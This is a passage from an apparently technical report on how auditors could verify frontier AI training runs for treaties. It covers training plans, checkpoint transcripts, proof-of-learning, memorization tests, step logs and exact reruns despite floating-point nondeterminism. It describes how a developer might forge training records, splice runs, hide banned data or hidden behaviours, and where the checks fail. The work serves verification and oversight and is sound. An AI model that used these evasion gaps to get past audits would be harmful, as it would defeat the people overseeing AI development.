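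A domestic regulator can often check later, since it may be able to fine a company or order it to withdraw a model. Rival states cannot easily make each other delete a finished model, so they have more reason to want approval before training, but also more reason to fear whoever can block it. One compromise would be to count the operations and search the data before training starts, then trace the data and inspect the code while training runs. If those slower checks found a violation, the developer would have to stop, and the computation already done would be wasted.

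### When the data does not exist yet

If the data for fine-tuning already exists, the auditor can examine the plan in the usual way. But the agreement has to say which changes to a model need a new plan. For comparison, a company in the EU that modifies another company's model generally takes on a provider's legal duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the example model, the threshold would be 4×10^24 operations. Fine-tuning it on 20 million banned tokens would take only 2.4×10^19, less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

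Rule 2 therefore needs a plan for every change to the weights, however small. Filtering the original training data gives some protection. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, which were trained on filtered data, withstood fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, but the example developer gets through that many tokens in only 15 training steps. Harack and colleagues add that if copies of the weights spread widely, fine-tuning becomes nearly impossible to govern fully.

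Reinforcement learning is harder to plan for, since the model writes much of its own training data along the way. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer could account for synthetic data by handing over the program that generated it. A plan can apply the same idea in advance by committing to the procedure:

- the starting weights and the questions or tasks for the model
- the program that scores the answers
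- the settings and random seed for generating answers
- a filter that every batch must pass before training
- limits on how many tokens the model may write and train on

The example developer's reinforcement learning, limited to 5 trillion tokens written and 1 trillion used for training, would add 3.2×10^24 operations. This would bring the total to 1.52×10^25, still under the cap. During training, the developer would commit to each batch of answers before using it, so that the auditor could later rerun the procedure on a sample.

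This gives the auditor less certainty than a finished dataset. For rule 2, the auditor can approve the tasks and the filter in advance, but cannot search answers the model has not yet written. The developer also cannot shuffle the data beforehand, which Baker and colleagues recommend as a defence against cheating through carefully ordered data. Some data comes from people or websites, so no seed can reproduce it. The plan can only name these sources and require the developer to log the data as it arrives.

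Plans also change during ordinary training. Engineers may skip a damaged file, move the weights in smaller steps or add new data. To keep a reliable history, the developer can record each amendment with the training step at which it takes effect, the hash of the previous version of the plan and the hash of the latest checkpoint. The developer then signs the amendment and sends it to the auditor before making the change. Because each version contains the hash of the one before, the developer cannot later remove or reorder amendments without the auditor noticing.

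The parties can agree in advance that small changes to settings require only notice, while new data, different starting weights or more computation require fresh approval. If the example developer wanted to add 2 trillion tokens at step 300,000, the total would rise to 1.76×10^25 operations, including reinforcement learning. The run would still comply with rule 1, but the auditor would have to search the new data before the developer used it.

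Urgent repairs may not be able to wait for approval. The developer could commit to the change immediately and continue at its own risk, knowing it might have to return to an earlier checkpoint. The auditor would also need to track unresolved problems. When a dataset fails a check, the toolkit by Cilla Ugarte and colleagues produces a machine-readable list of open items linked to the findings. An auditor could attach a similar list to a conditional approval.

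## How can a training transcript show how a model was made?

A training transcript records what a developer did during a training run. Its checkpoints divide the run into segments. An auditor can load the checkpoint at the start of a segment, train on the data listed for that segment, and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

If the example developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the run has 500 segments of 20 billion tokens each. To continue training from a checkpoint, the auditor needs the optimizer's state as well as the weights. With Adam, a common setup stores 14 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight itself, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for running averages of earlier gradients. A checkpoint of 200 billion weights takes 2.8 terabytes, and 500 of them take 1.4 petabytes. Storing them at $20 per terabyte would cost $28,000 a month. That is little compared with the training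 itself, which would cost about $17 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, say that a transcript must be faithful and unique. A transcript is faithful if training on the declared data with the declared settings produces the declared checkpoints and the final weights. It is unique if the developer could not find a different dataset that also produces the same final weights through valid training. Without uniqueness, a developer could train on banned data and then invent a harmless history for the same model.

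Rerunning segments tests faithfulness but not uniqueness. Every segment could rerun perfectly even if the "random" starting weights came from an earlier run.

### Rerunning part of the training

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) describes an early scheme for checking a training run from its checkpoints. Berghoff, of Germany's federal office for information security, was worried about attackers slipping harmful data into training. Whoever trains the model puts each checkpoint into a Merkle tree, along with its step number and a list of the data used before the next checkpoint, and signs the root. A verifier later picks some segments between checkpoints at random, checks their contents against the root and repeats the training steps.

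The formula for sampling log entries applies to segments too. Suppose 5 of the example's 500 segments are false and the auditor reruns 10. The chance of missing all five is about 0.99^10, or 90%. Rerunning those 10 segments takes 2.4×10^23 operations, or 2% of the run, which would take 1,000 chips a week at 40% of their peak speed. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment, the auditor would have to rerun 225 segments, or 45% of the training.

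Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested this arithmetic on three types of small neural network with up to 500,000 weights. They simulated runs in which the trainer had made up 10% of the record, then reran 10 random segments of each. The formula predicts that at most 35% of such runs would pass, and between 31% and 49% did, depending on the type of network. When half the record was false, none passed. They also tried to detect false records from statistics that the trainer reported for each step, such as the size of the gradient. This barely distinguished false runs from honest ones, because the false records contained copies of real statistics with a little noise added. An auditor should therefore calculate such statistics from the checkpoints and data instead of accepting the developer's figures.

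With shorter segments, an auditor can check more of them using the same computation. *OVIG* (2026), another scheme for rerunning training between committed checkpoints, treats segment length as a trade-off between finer checks and the burden of keeping evidence. If the example developer saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, the auditor could rerun 100 short segments for the same 2% of the run. If 1% of the segments were false, the chance of finding one would rise from 10% to 64%, but the checkpoints would take up 14 petabytes.

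The developer could save space by deleting most checkpoints early. In the scheme by Nguyen and colleagues, the developer commits to a batch of checkpoints, the auditor picks some segments from that batch, and the developer deletes the rest. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their measurements. But if the developer knows that the auditor will pick ten segments in total, it can falsify the remainder of the run without risk after the tenth pick. The auditor can prevent this by giving every segment the same chance of selection, regardless of earlier picks.

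Berghoff noticed another weakness in random sampling. Verifiers cannot tell how many steps a segment really contained without rerunning it, so a single false segment could hide a lot of training. Berghoff suggested that verifiers sample segments with unusually large weight changes more often, but warned that a dishonest trainer might find ways to even them out.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues developed the idea further in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), with commercial disputes in mind, such as those between two companies claiming the same model, or between a customer and the party it paid to train one. The party that did the training can produce the intermediate steps, and the researchers argued that inventing these steps should take at least as much computation as real training.

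The trainer logs the settings, the weights at regular intervals, and a list of the data used in each step, with hashes of that data. The data can stay private until the verifier asks for it. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and reruns the segments with the largest changes from each epoch, or full pass through the data. Jia and colleagues chose the largest changes because honest updates tend to be small and a forger's errors should be easier to spot in large ones. Hardware can make two honest runs differ slightly, so the verifier accepts a result within an agreed tolerance. A statistical test also checks whether the starting weights look like random numbers of the declared kind.

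According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), later research showed that false records could pass proof-of-learning checks and took few resources to produce.

Even a version without these weaknesses would set too low a standard for many audits. A thief gains little from a stolen model if forging its training history takes as much computation as training a new one, but a developer hiding banned data may be willing to use that much. Choi and colleagues therefore defined a stricter goal, proof-of-training-data, which has to hold against any forger with a feasible amount of computation. Baker and colleagues point out that the easier standard might be enough if compute accounting showed that the developer did not have much spare computing capacity for a forgery.

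### Tying a run to its data

The protocol that Choi and colleagues propose ties the starting weights and the order of the data to the dataset itself:

1. The developer hashes every item in its dataset, joins the hashes together with a random number, and hashes the result to get a seed.
2. A public program expands the seed into the starting weights and a random order for the data. The developer sets aside the last items in that order and does not train on them.
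3. The developer trains on the rest in the declared order and saves checkpoints along the way.
4. The auditor recomputes the seed from the dataset and confirms that it gives the declared starting weights and order.
5. For every segment, the auditor runs some cheap tests, which look for signs that the model really trained on the declared data at that point.
6. The auditor reruns any segment that looks suspicious, plus some chosen at random.

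As a formula, the seed is

s = H(H(d1) ∘ H(d2) ∘ … ∘ H(da) ∘ r)

H is the hash function, d1 to da are the items in the dataset, r is the random number, and ∘ means joining two strings end to end.

Changing one character of one item in the dataset changes the seed, which unpredictably changes the starting weights and the order of all the data. A forger who wants to claim that an existing model was trained on a harmless dataset therefore cannot tailor the data or the starting weights to fit the model's final weights.

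Choi and colleagues argue that this works, but do not claim to have proved it. They reason that a large neural network can end up with a vast number of different final weights, so a random starting point is very unlikely to lead to one particular set. The argument fails for some simple models, which end up with nearly the same weights wherever they start. In their scheme the developer also picks r, a 32-bit number with about four billion possible values, so that it can repeat an experiment with different seeds. An agreement could have the auditor contribute a number to the seed, as with the random starting weights for a training plan, so that the developer no longer controls the seed alone.

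For the reruns in step 6, the auditor needs a measure of how closely two results agree. Let V be the weights at the start of the segment, W the declared weights at the end, and W′ the weights from the auditor's rerun. With ‖A − B‖ for the distance between two sets of weights, the error is

e = ‖W′ − W‖ ÷ ½(‖W′ − V‖ + ‖W − V‖)

If the weights moved 100 units in both runs and finished 1 unit apart, the error is 1%. The auditor rejects the segment if the error is larger than the agreed tolerance.

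### Has the model memorized its latest data?

The most original of the tests that need little compute uses a side effect of training. Just after a model trains on a text, it predicts that text slightly better than similar texts it has not trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues. A checkpoint therefore carries traces of the data used just before it was saved.

The loss, L(d, W), measures how badly a model with weights W predicts a text d. Choi and colleagues define memorization as

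M(d, W) = average of L(d′, W) over the held-out texts d′ − L(d, W)

The held-out texts are the ones that the developer set aside in step 2. If the model's average loss on them is 3.00 and its loss on a certain training text is 2.90, M is 0.10 for that text. Some texts are simply easier to predict than others, so the auditor also looks at how much M has changed since the previous checkpoint:

Δ(d, i) = M(d, W(i)) − M(d, W(i−1))

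Suppose M for this text was 0.02 at checkpoint 6 and 0.10 at checkpoint 7. The increase of 0.08 suggests that the model trained on the text in segment 7. One text is weak evidence, so the auditor repeats the measurement for many texts.

To test the order of the data, the auditor finds the median jump at a checkpoint for texts from the whole training set, then counts how many texts from the declared segment have a larger jump. If the declared order were false, about half of them would have one. If 600 out of 1,000 do, the probability of this happening by chance is less than one in a billion.

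A similar comparison shows whether the developer skipped some of the data it declared. The auditor finds the level that 10% of the jumps for held-out texts fall below. A skipped text should behave like a held-out one, so its jump has a 10% chance of being below that level. If 2% of the jumps in a segment are below it, the developer skipped at most about 20% of the segment. The true share may be much smaller, because the jumps for some texts the model trained on will also be below the level.

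### What the experiments found

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. The run had 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000. They also examined published checkpoints from three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, because Pythia's makers had released the exact order of the training data.

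In the GPT-2 run, average memorization of each segment of training data peaked at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on it. The pattern was visible in a sample of only 1% of the data, and sometimes in 0.1%. It was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for audits of leading developers. In the smallest Pythia model, it became faint near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less, but it remained clear in the largest.

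They then simulated several kinds of false transcript:

| False transcript | What revealed it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints from two different runs joined together | A large jump in the weights at the join; no memory of the data declared before it |
| Checkpoints calculated by blending others, without training | No memorization of the declared data, even though the loss on held-out texts looked normal |
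| Undeclared data added to a segment | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by a rerun; the memorization test found nothing |
| Declared data left out of a segment | Too many texts with low memorization, even when only 5% of the data was missing |

The joined transcript contains only one false transition, so an auditor who reruns 10 of 500 segments has a 2% chance of including it. Tests that take little compute therefore have to cover every segment. Baker and colleagues make the same point about records spliced together from different runs.

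To test whether undeclared data could be detected, the researchers added either 50% more web text or 5% computer code to one of the 18 segments. The memorization test could not detect either, because the auditor does not know which undeclared texts to try. The change in weights pointed to the right segment, and rerunning that segment then gave a result well outside normal variation.

Memorization tests on 1% of the data take about 1.3% as much computation as the training run. The auditor makes four loss measurements for each segment: on the segment's own texts at two checkpoints, on some held-out texts, and on some texts from the rest of the training set. Each measurement takes about a third of the computation needed to train on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3. In the example, the memorization tests and 10 segment reruns would together take 3.3% of the run's computation, or about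 12 days on 1,000 chips. The memorization tests need only the weights from each checkpoint, which total 200 terabytes.

These tests would work well for checking compliance with rule 1. The developer has declared 1.2×10^25 operations, so to break the cap within this run it would have to hide at least another 8×10^24, two-thirds of the declared amount. If it did so by doubling the data in two-thirds of the segments, 10 random reruns would miss all the altered segments in only about 1 in 59,000 audits. This transcript would not show operations from a separate, undeclared run.

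Rule 2 is much harder to check. A collection of 20 million banned tokens would add only 0.1% to the data in one segment, and the smallest addition tested was 5%. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect small additions, or small changes to the weights that might give a model a hidden behaviour. An auditor rerunning 10 random segments would have only a 2% chance of including the one with the banned tokens, and would then need a tight enough tolerance to notice the difference.

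### More ways to rule out a false transcript

The protocol is a collection of tests without a mathematical guarantee, so someone may find a forgery that passes them all. Baker and colleagues, who are concerned with agreements between states, list further constraints that an auditor could impose on a rerun:

| Constraint | What the auditor would check |
|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Compute accounting leaves the developer little spare capacity for inventing a transcript |
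| Intermediate results | The rerun reproduces values from inside the computation, such as the optimizer's state, as well as the weights |
| Secure logs | The rerun reproduces values that the chips, or devices on the network, recorded during training |
| Timing | Certain values existed by a certain time, or appeared in a certain order |
| Scaling laws | The model improves with more data at about the rate that other models do |
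| Varied gradients | Most gradients in a sample differ clearly from one another |
| Deliberate changes | Changing the data, the weights or the training algorithm has the expected effect |

Each of these constraints would leave a forger fewer ways to fake a transcript. With a timing constraint, for example, the auditor could send the developer a fresh number partway through training, which the developer would have to use in the next steps. The developer could not have computed any values that depend on that number before the auditor sent it.

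The scaling-law check is less precise. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how loss falls as a model gets larger and trains on more data, but they are approximate and may not hold for a new design. An honest developer with an unusually good algorithm could fail the check, so the check seems better suited to choosing which segments to rerun than to deciding whether a developer cheated.

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues said it was unclear which combination of constraints would be enough. They called the experimental evidence limited and cited only Choi and colleagues, who had tested memorization, data order and jumps in the weights but had not explicitly addressed dishonest training code. Randomizing the data order may defeat some such code, but the auditor would still need the code checks from the training plan.

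### Recording every step

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, address the gaps between checkpoints differently, with software that adds a short record to a signed chain after every training step. Each record contains a hash of the data and fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's state before and after the step. The fingerprints after one step must match those before the next, so a developer cannot swap the weights between steps unnoticed.

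Hashing all the weights at every step would take too long, so the software multiplies each table of weights by a fixed table with fewer columns and hashes the much smaller result. Liu and Sharma prove that any change to the weights that leaves this result the same must affect many weights at once. They also tried to train a model of 100 million weights to behave differently without changing its hash, but found no way to change its outputs meaningfully without detection.

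The software also replays a random 1% of the steps and checks that each one follows the declared training procedure. In tests where data was added, removed or swapped, this caught nearly all the changes that were large enough, according to earlier research, to poison a model. The statistical method by Choi and colleagues did not reliably detect added data in the same comparison.

In the example, the software would replay about 5,000 of the 500,000 steps. If 300 steps were false, it would catch at least one of them 95% of the time, even if all 300 fell in the same segment. An auditor who instead reran 10 whole segments would pick that segment only 2% of the time. But if just one step were false, the software would replay it only 1% of the time.

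The chain also helps with rule 2, because an auditor can use its hashes to check whether the training data contained a particular passage word for word.

The largest model in these tests had 2.02 billion weights and ran on two graphics chips. The software made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. A 19% slowdown would add almost a week to the example run and about $3 million to its cost, at $2 per chip-hour. The developer would pay most of this, whereas reruns after training mainly use the auditor's computers.

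The main obstacle for a treaty is trust in the software. Saving the full state after every step is impractical, so the replays take place during training, on the developer's own machines. A program on those machines signs the records, and Liu and Sharma disguise its code and keys so that the developer cannot easily copy or alter them. They assume the disguise holds, which may be reasonable for the public leaderboard of research models they have built. But a rival state would have the time and expertise to attack the disguise. A treaty would probably need the signing program to run on hardware that both sides had examined.

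### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A developer usually trains a model in several stages, and each stage needs its own transcript. Jia and colleagues call for a chain of trust, in which anyone who starts from existing weights must also supply the proof for those weights. The final checkpoint of one stage must match the starting point of the next. The verifier keeps a list of proofs that have already passed, so it does not have to recheck the original training whenever someone fine-tunes the model.

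The chance of a false alarm grows with each training stage. If a genuine transcript passes 99% of the time, a model trained in five stages with genuine transcripts passes all five checks about 95% of the time. The parties would need a way to investigate a failed stage without treating the whole model as forged.

Small fine-tuning runs take so little compute that an auditor could repeat them in full. With 100 chips at 40% of their peak speed, training the example model on another 20 million tokens would take ten minutes, and the 300 million tokens of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* would take two and a half hours. The auditor would not need to sample segments, and could catch even a small addition of banned text if the rerun was precise enough. Cryptographic proofs may eventually offer an alternative to rerunning, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes one for fine-tuning.

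Reinforcement learning does not fit the protocol by Choi and colleagues, because the seed depends on the whole dataset and the model has not yet generated most of its data when training begins. For developers who receive data in large batches, they suggest a partial solution in which the developer computes a new seed for each batch before training on it. Each batch has to be large enough that the developer cannot try every order and pick a convenient one. Many reinforcement learning methods use each small set of answers almost immediately, so this solution may not work for them.

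An auditor could rerun the writing and scoring of answers, as well as the training steps, only if the transcript also included each answer's task, random seed and score, and the version of the weights that produced it. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the developer did not generate the data in a way that would help a forger. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Liu and Sharma tested their methods on reinforcement learning, which can make up a large share of a modern model's training.

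### The distance to frontier runs

The GPT-2 run took about 6.5×10^18 operations, so the example run is nearly two million times as large. Each of its 500 segments would take more than 3,000 times as much computation as the whole GPT-2 run. The largest model Liu and Sharma tested is closer, but the example model is still 100 times its size and trains on 10,000 chips instead of two.

Mathematical proof of the whole run is even further from being feasible. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *zkLLMPoT* that it takes too much computation to be practical for models of this type. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a more practical proposal by Yonadav Shavit, in which inspectors compare the transcript with logs from a sample of the chips and do the work on a cluster that both sides trust.

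That cluster would need enough memory to load the example's 2.8-terabyte checkpoints, and chips similar enough to the developer's to reproduce their results. A government that reran every training run in full would need as much computing capacity as all the developers it audited. Where the auditor cannot get suitable hardware, Choi and colleagues suggest it could ask the developer to rerun a chosen segment and save checkpoints more often. The auditor would then examine the shorter segments between those checkpoints in the same way, and continue until the segments were small enough for it to rerun.

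*Verde* (2025) uses a similar procedure to settle disputes between parties who report different results from running the same training program. They find the first checkpoint at which they disagree, rerun the segment before it with more frequent checkpoints, and repeat this until they reach a single step. If the auditor and the example developer disagreed about a 1,000-step segment, they could compare checkpoints every 100 steps, then every 10, then at each step. Each side would rerun 1,110 steps, or about 0.2% of the training. A neutral referee would then need to examine only one step, which 100 chips could repeat in ten minutes. The procedure works only if results from honest reruns match closely enough for the parties to tell where the real disagreement begins.

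## Can an auditor repeat a computation exactly?

When an auditor reruns a segment of training, rounding often makes the result differ slightly from the declared checkpoint, even if the developer was honest. Chips store numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of digits, and they round after almost every addition, so the total depends on the order of the additions.

Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

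- (1,000 + 4) + 4: the first sum, 1,004, rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,004 again, which rounds to 1,000.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4): the first sum is 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

Real chips keep more digits, but running a language model takes an enormous number of additions. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding the same eight numbers in random orders gave 102 different totals.

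### Why two honest runs differ

A chip that adds the same numbers in the same order gets the same total every time, so the auditor has to find out what changed the order. Small programs called kernels carry out each operation in a model, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A kernel divides long sums among the chip's many cores and then combines the partial sums. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested what makes the results of inference vary on Nvidia chips:

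- **Number format.** Developers often serve models with fewer digits per weight to save memory. Changes of format caused the largest differences.
- **Kernels.** Different kernels divide the same sum differently. The choice of kernel for attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, had the next largest effect.
- **Chip model.** The circuits fix the order of the smallest sums, and each chip model has its own approximations for functions such as exponentials. Two cards of the same model gave identical results.
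- **Software version.** A new version may choose other kernels. One upgrade of Nvidia's software changed a model's internal values by 1–5%, while another changed nothing.
- **Parallel layout.** Splitting one multiplication across several chips also splits its sums. Placing whole layers of the model on separate chips made no difference.
- **Batch size.** The number of requests that a chip processes together affects how kernels divide the work.

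Users of AI services get varying answers to the same prompt mainly because batch size changes with how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab asked a model about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with a setting that always picks the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". In models that reason at length, an early split like this can lead to a different chain of thought and affect accuracy, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

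A few kernels let each core add its partial sum to the total as soon as it finishes (atomic addition). The order of the additions then depends on which cores finish first, so even two runs on the same chip can differ. In inference, Cankaya found this only in certain kernels for compressed models. It is more common in training, during the backward pass, which calculates the gradients. When *DASH* (2026) compared repeated backward passes through the same attention operation, the largest differences in the gradients averaged 0.0002 to 0.0005.

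Small differences grow over a long training run. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of Nvidia chip, with the same data order and random seed. The models' weights drifted further apart as training went on.

### Accepting a tolerance

The auditor can accept any result within an agreed distance of the declared one. *DiFR* (2025) and other statistical checks of served outputs work this way. The distance has to be large enough that honest developers pass but small enough that false records fail.

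Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, set a separate threshold for every operation in a model. They ran 50 inputs on four types of chip and compared the results for each pair of chips. For each operation, they multiplied the largest differences by three as a safety margin. In tests on 1,000 honest inputs, no run failed. They also searched for small changes that would alter a model's answer while keeping every operation within its threshold, and found none.

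An auditor could instead set the limits by calculating the worst rounding error that theory allows. For language models, these limits were 100 to 1,000 times looser than measured ones. With the looser limits, up to 2.4% of attempts to change the answer of a model with 8 billion weights succeeded.

These results are encouraging, but they cover only inference with 32-bit numbers, and developers commonly use shorter formats, which round more coarsely. They also cover only attacks meant to change the model's answer. Cankaya is more concerned about dishonesty that leaves the answer looking normal, such as messages hidden in the outputs, altered software, or undeclared requests that share a batch with declared ones. Statistical checks can limit how much a developer hides in this way, but the developer can still blame a discrepancy on rounding noise unless the check requires an exact match.

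A single rerun may land unusually close to or far from the declared result by chance, so *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) uses the median distance over several reruns. This reduces the effect of chance, but a declared result that is wrong by less than the threshold still passes.

Rule 2 shows why this matters in training. The 20 million banned tokens would fill one step of a 1,000-step segment. If that step accounted for 0.1% of the change in the weights, an auditor using a tolerance of 1% would probably miss it. If the auditor could repeat the segment exactly, changing even one token should give a different hash.

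### Removing the differences

Srivastava and colleagues had the developer calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer of the model. Most differences between chips affect only the last digits, so rounding removes them. Rounding fails when a value lies near a boundary. For example, if two parties round to whole numbers, one with 2.4999 gets 2 and the other with 2.5001 gets 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way. A dishonest developer could choose roundings to its advantage, but it would still have to train on the declared data, and the auditor needed to copy only about 20 to 25 choices per step.

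The size of the log is the main obstacle. For GPT-2, the log took up 20 megabytes per step of 512 tokens. At that rate, the log for the example's 10 trillion tokens would take up about 390 petabytes, and a larger model would produce more log data per token.

*Verde* avoids the log by fixing the order of the additions. Its library, RepOps, lets a chip's cores work on different entries of a table at the same time, but adds up the terms within each entry in a set order. The same program then gives the same bits on different chips, as long as the chips follow the same arithmetic standard. RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers and one chip at a time.

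Thinking Machines Lab used a similar idea for inference. Its batch-invariant kernels split each sum the same way no matter how many requests the chip is processing. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

Cankaya left the serving software unchanged and recorded the conditions instead. With the same chip model, software, number format, layout and batch size, repeated runs matched bit for bit unless a kernel used atomic addition. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding decision of four Nvidia chip models. For one part of a model with 4 billion weights, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. An auditor might therefore not need the same type of chip as the developer, which would help a state that cannot buy it.

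| Work | What the researchers tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Training an image model of 23 million weights and fine-tuning GPT-2, across three chip types | 20–40% more time for the developer and 30–70% more for the auditor, plus the log |
| *Verde* | Training a Llama model of 1 billion weights on a single chip | 67% more time on an A100 chip; 374% more on an older T4 |
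| Thinking Machines Lab | Serving 1,000 requests with a model of 8 billion weights on one chip | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| Cankaya | Serving models with unmodified software | No slowdown; one extra number per pass through the model |

Engineers have since reduced the slowdown that deterministic kernels cause. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large Chinese models, describes batch-invariant, deterministic kernels for both training and inference with minimal overhead. *Detent* (2026) makes popular serving programs batch-invariant across several chips at close to their normal speed. Developers also want determinism because it helps them trace faults in training, so they would have a use for it beyond complying with an agreement that required it.

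### What the developer has to record

A rerun can match exactly only if the auditor knows the conditions of the original run. For inference, Cankaya lists the chip model, the weights, the parallel layout, the software and the batch size. The auditor also needs the random seed and the settings for choosing tokens. Repeating a training run requires more information, because many chips contribute to every step.

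| Item | What it costs the auditor if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Chip model | A rerun or emulation for every model the developer might have used |
| Weights in the exact format served | No exact match is possible |
| Parallel layout | A rerun for every plausible layout |
| Software versions and custom kernels | A rerun for every likely version; nobody can guess a custom kernel |
| Batch size at each pass | Too many combinations to try, unless the kernels are batch-invariant |
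| Random seed and sampling settings | The auditor can check the model's probabilities, but not whether it drew the declared token |
| Training only: which data each chip processed, and in what order | Different partial sums from the first step |
| Training only: the order in which the chips' gradients were added | A mismatch after the first step, even with the right data |
| Training only: the optimizer's state at each checkpoint | The auditor cannot resume there and has to start from an earlier, complete checkpoint |

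Each missing item multiplies the number of reruns an auditor may need. With four possible chip models, ten software versions and five layouts, the auditor might have to rerun a log entry 200 times. When nobody can recover an item, the auditor has to accept a result that matches within a tolerance instead of exactly.

Most of this information rarely changes, so the developer can record it once and commit to it. Batch size changes constantly, but recording it takes only one number per pass. In Cankaya's tests, the content of the other requests in a batch never affected the result, so the auditor does not need to read other users' prompts. If the server mixes requests at different stages in one pass, the log also has to include their lengths and stages.

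The developer does not have to keep every intermediate value either, because a hash of one value late in the calculation depends on almost everything before it. Checking 3,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens each from the example's logs would take 1.2×10^18 operations. By Cankaya's estimates of processor speed and of the extra work in emulation, the auditor would need at least nine ordinary server processors to do this in a day.

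Batch-invariant kernels make reruns easier but remove some evidence, because their outputs do not depend on the batch size. With ordinary kernels, an undeclared request in a batch can change the rounding in the outputs of the declared requests. An exact rerun may therefore reveal the undeclared request, though some batch sizes give identical results. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels that are sensitive to whatever the auditor wants to verify.

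### When the results do not match

A mismatch may come from a clerical error, such as the wrong software version in the log, so the auditor should first check the recorded conditions. If they are right, the parties can look for the source of the disagreement. After *Verde*'s procedure has found the first training step on which they disagree, it narrows the dispute to one operation within that step:

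1. Each party lists the step's operations in order, with hashes of the inputs and outputs of each one.
2. The referee finds the first operation where the lists differ.
3. If the parties describe different operations, the referee checks which one belongs to the agreed program.
4. If the inputs differ, the referee traces them to the starting checkpoint, the data or an earlier operation that both parties accept.
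5. If only the outputs differ, the referee repeats that operation.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources that the model requires. Yao and colleagues use a similar search when the parties' results only have to match within a tolerance. Their search splits the disputed part in two each round, and it reached a single operation in 11 to 13 rounds. The party that raised the dispute had to do 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as one pass through the model.

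An auditor who finds the wrong operation still doesn't know why it was wrong. Chips sometimes produce incorrect results without signalling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists ageing parts and manufacturing defects among the causes, and notes that some faults come and go with temperature, workload or power. The auditor could repeat the operation on the original chip, but an intermittent fault may not return. Nor can the auditor identify the cause from the number of wrong values, since *TrainSDC* (2026) deals with faults that damage many values as well as faults that damage few.

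The developer can avoid many of these disputes by catching faults during training. *TrainSDC* repeats some calculations and reruns suspicious steps. An agreement could require the developer to log each fault and its repair immediately, before the auditor picks a sample. A fault the developer logged at the time is more believable than one it discovers during an audit.

The parties can also compare the number of mismatches with the number expected from the usual fault rate. Suppose undetected faults spoil, on average, one of the example's 500 segments, and the auditor reruns 10. One mismatch would occur in about 2% of honest audits, so it would justify more reruns but not an accusation. Two or more would occur in only about one in 5,600 honest audits, assuming the faults are independent. However, a single defective chip could spoil many segments, so the auditor should check whether the mismatches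 came from the same machine.

### From inference to large training runs

Exact repetition is most advanced for inference. Cankaya's repeated runs also matched for several large sparse models with contexts of about 120,000 tokens, but the emulator covers only dense models and Nvidia chips.

Researchers have repeated smaller training jobs exactly. *ReplayAudit* (2026) replayed 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched the original bit for bit. This approach suits the short fine-tuning runs that an auditor would want to repeat in full under rule 2. *FoldAttention* (2026) replaced the atomic additions in attention with sums that do not depend on the order of addition. Three runs of 2,000 steps from scratch then gave identical weights. For a model of 1 billion weights, a training step took at most 0.5% longer than with ordinary kernels.

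Large runs add another source of variation. Each chip calculates gradients for its share of the data, and the network adds them together in an order that depends on how the chips are connected as well as on the kernels. Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, describe Meta's software for clusters of more than 100,000 chips. If chips fail and the developer continues with fewer, the order may change partway through the run, so the transcript has to record when this happens. *OVIG* describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in heavily optimized training, especially on a mixture of chip types.

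*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes how an auditor can repeat training without an equally large cluster. The developer fixes the order in which the chips' gradients are added, both within each machine and between machines. The auditor then uses one device to do each chip's work in turn, adds the gradients in the same order, and updates the weights. The result can match the original bit for bit, even though the developer's chips ran in parallel.

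The amount of computation stays the same, however. One step of the example takes 2.4×10^19 operations, or about 17 hours on one chip at 40% of its peak speed, if the chip could hold the model. A 1,000-step segment would take almost two years on one chip or a week on 100, but the auditor would have to spread the work over the 100 chips without changing the order of additions in any sum.

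## What can model weights show, and is the audited model the one in use?

Rerunning the training can show where a set of weights came from. The auditor also needs to know what the finished model can do, and whether users get their answers from that model or from another one. An auditor who has a copy of the weights, or who can run tests on a copy that stays in a secure facility, can use it in several ways:

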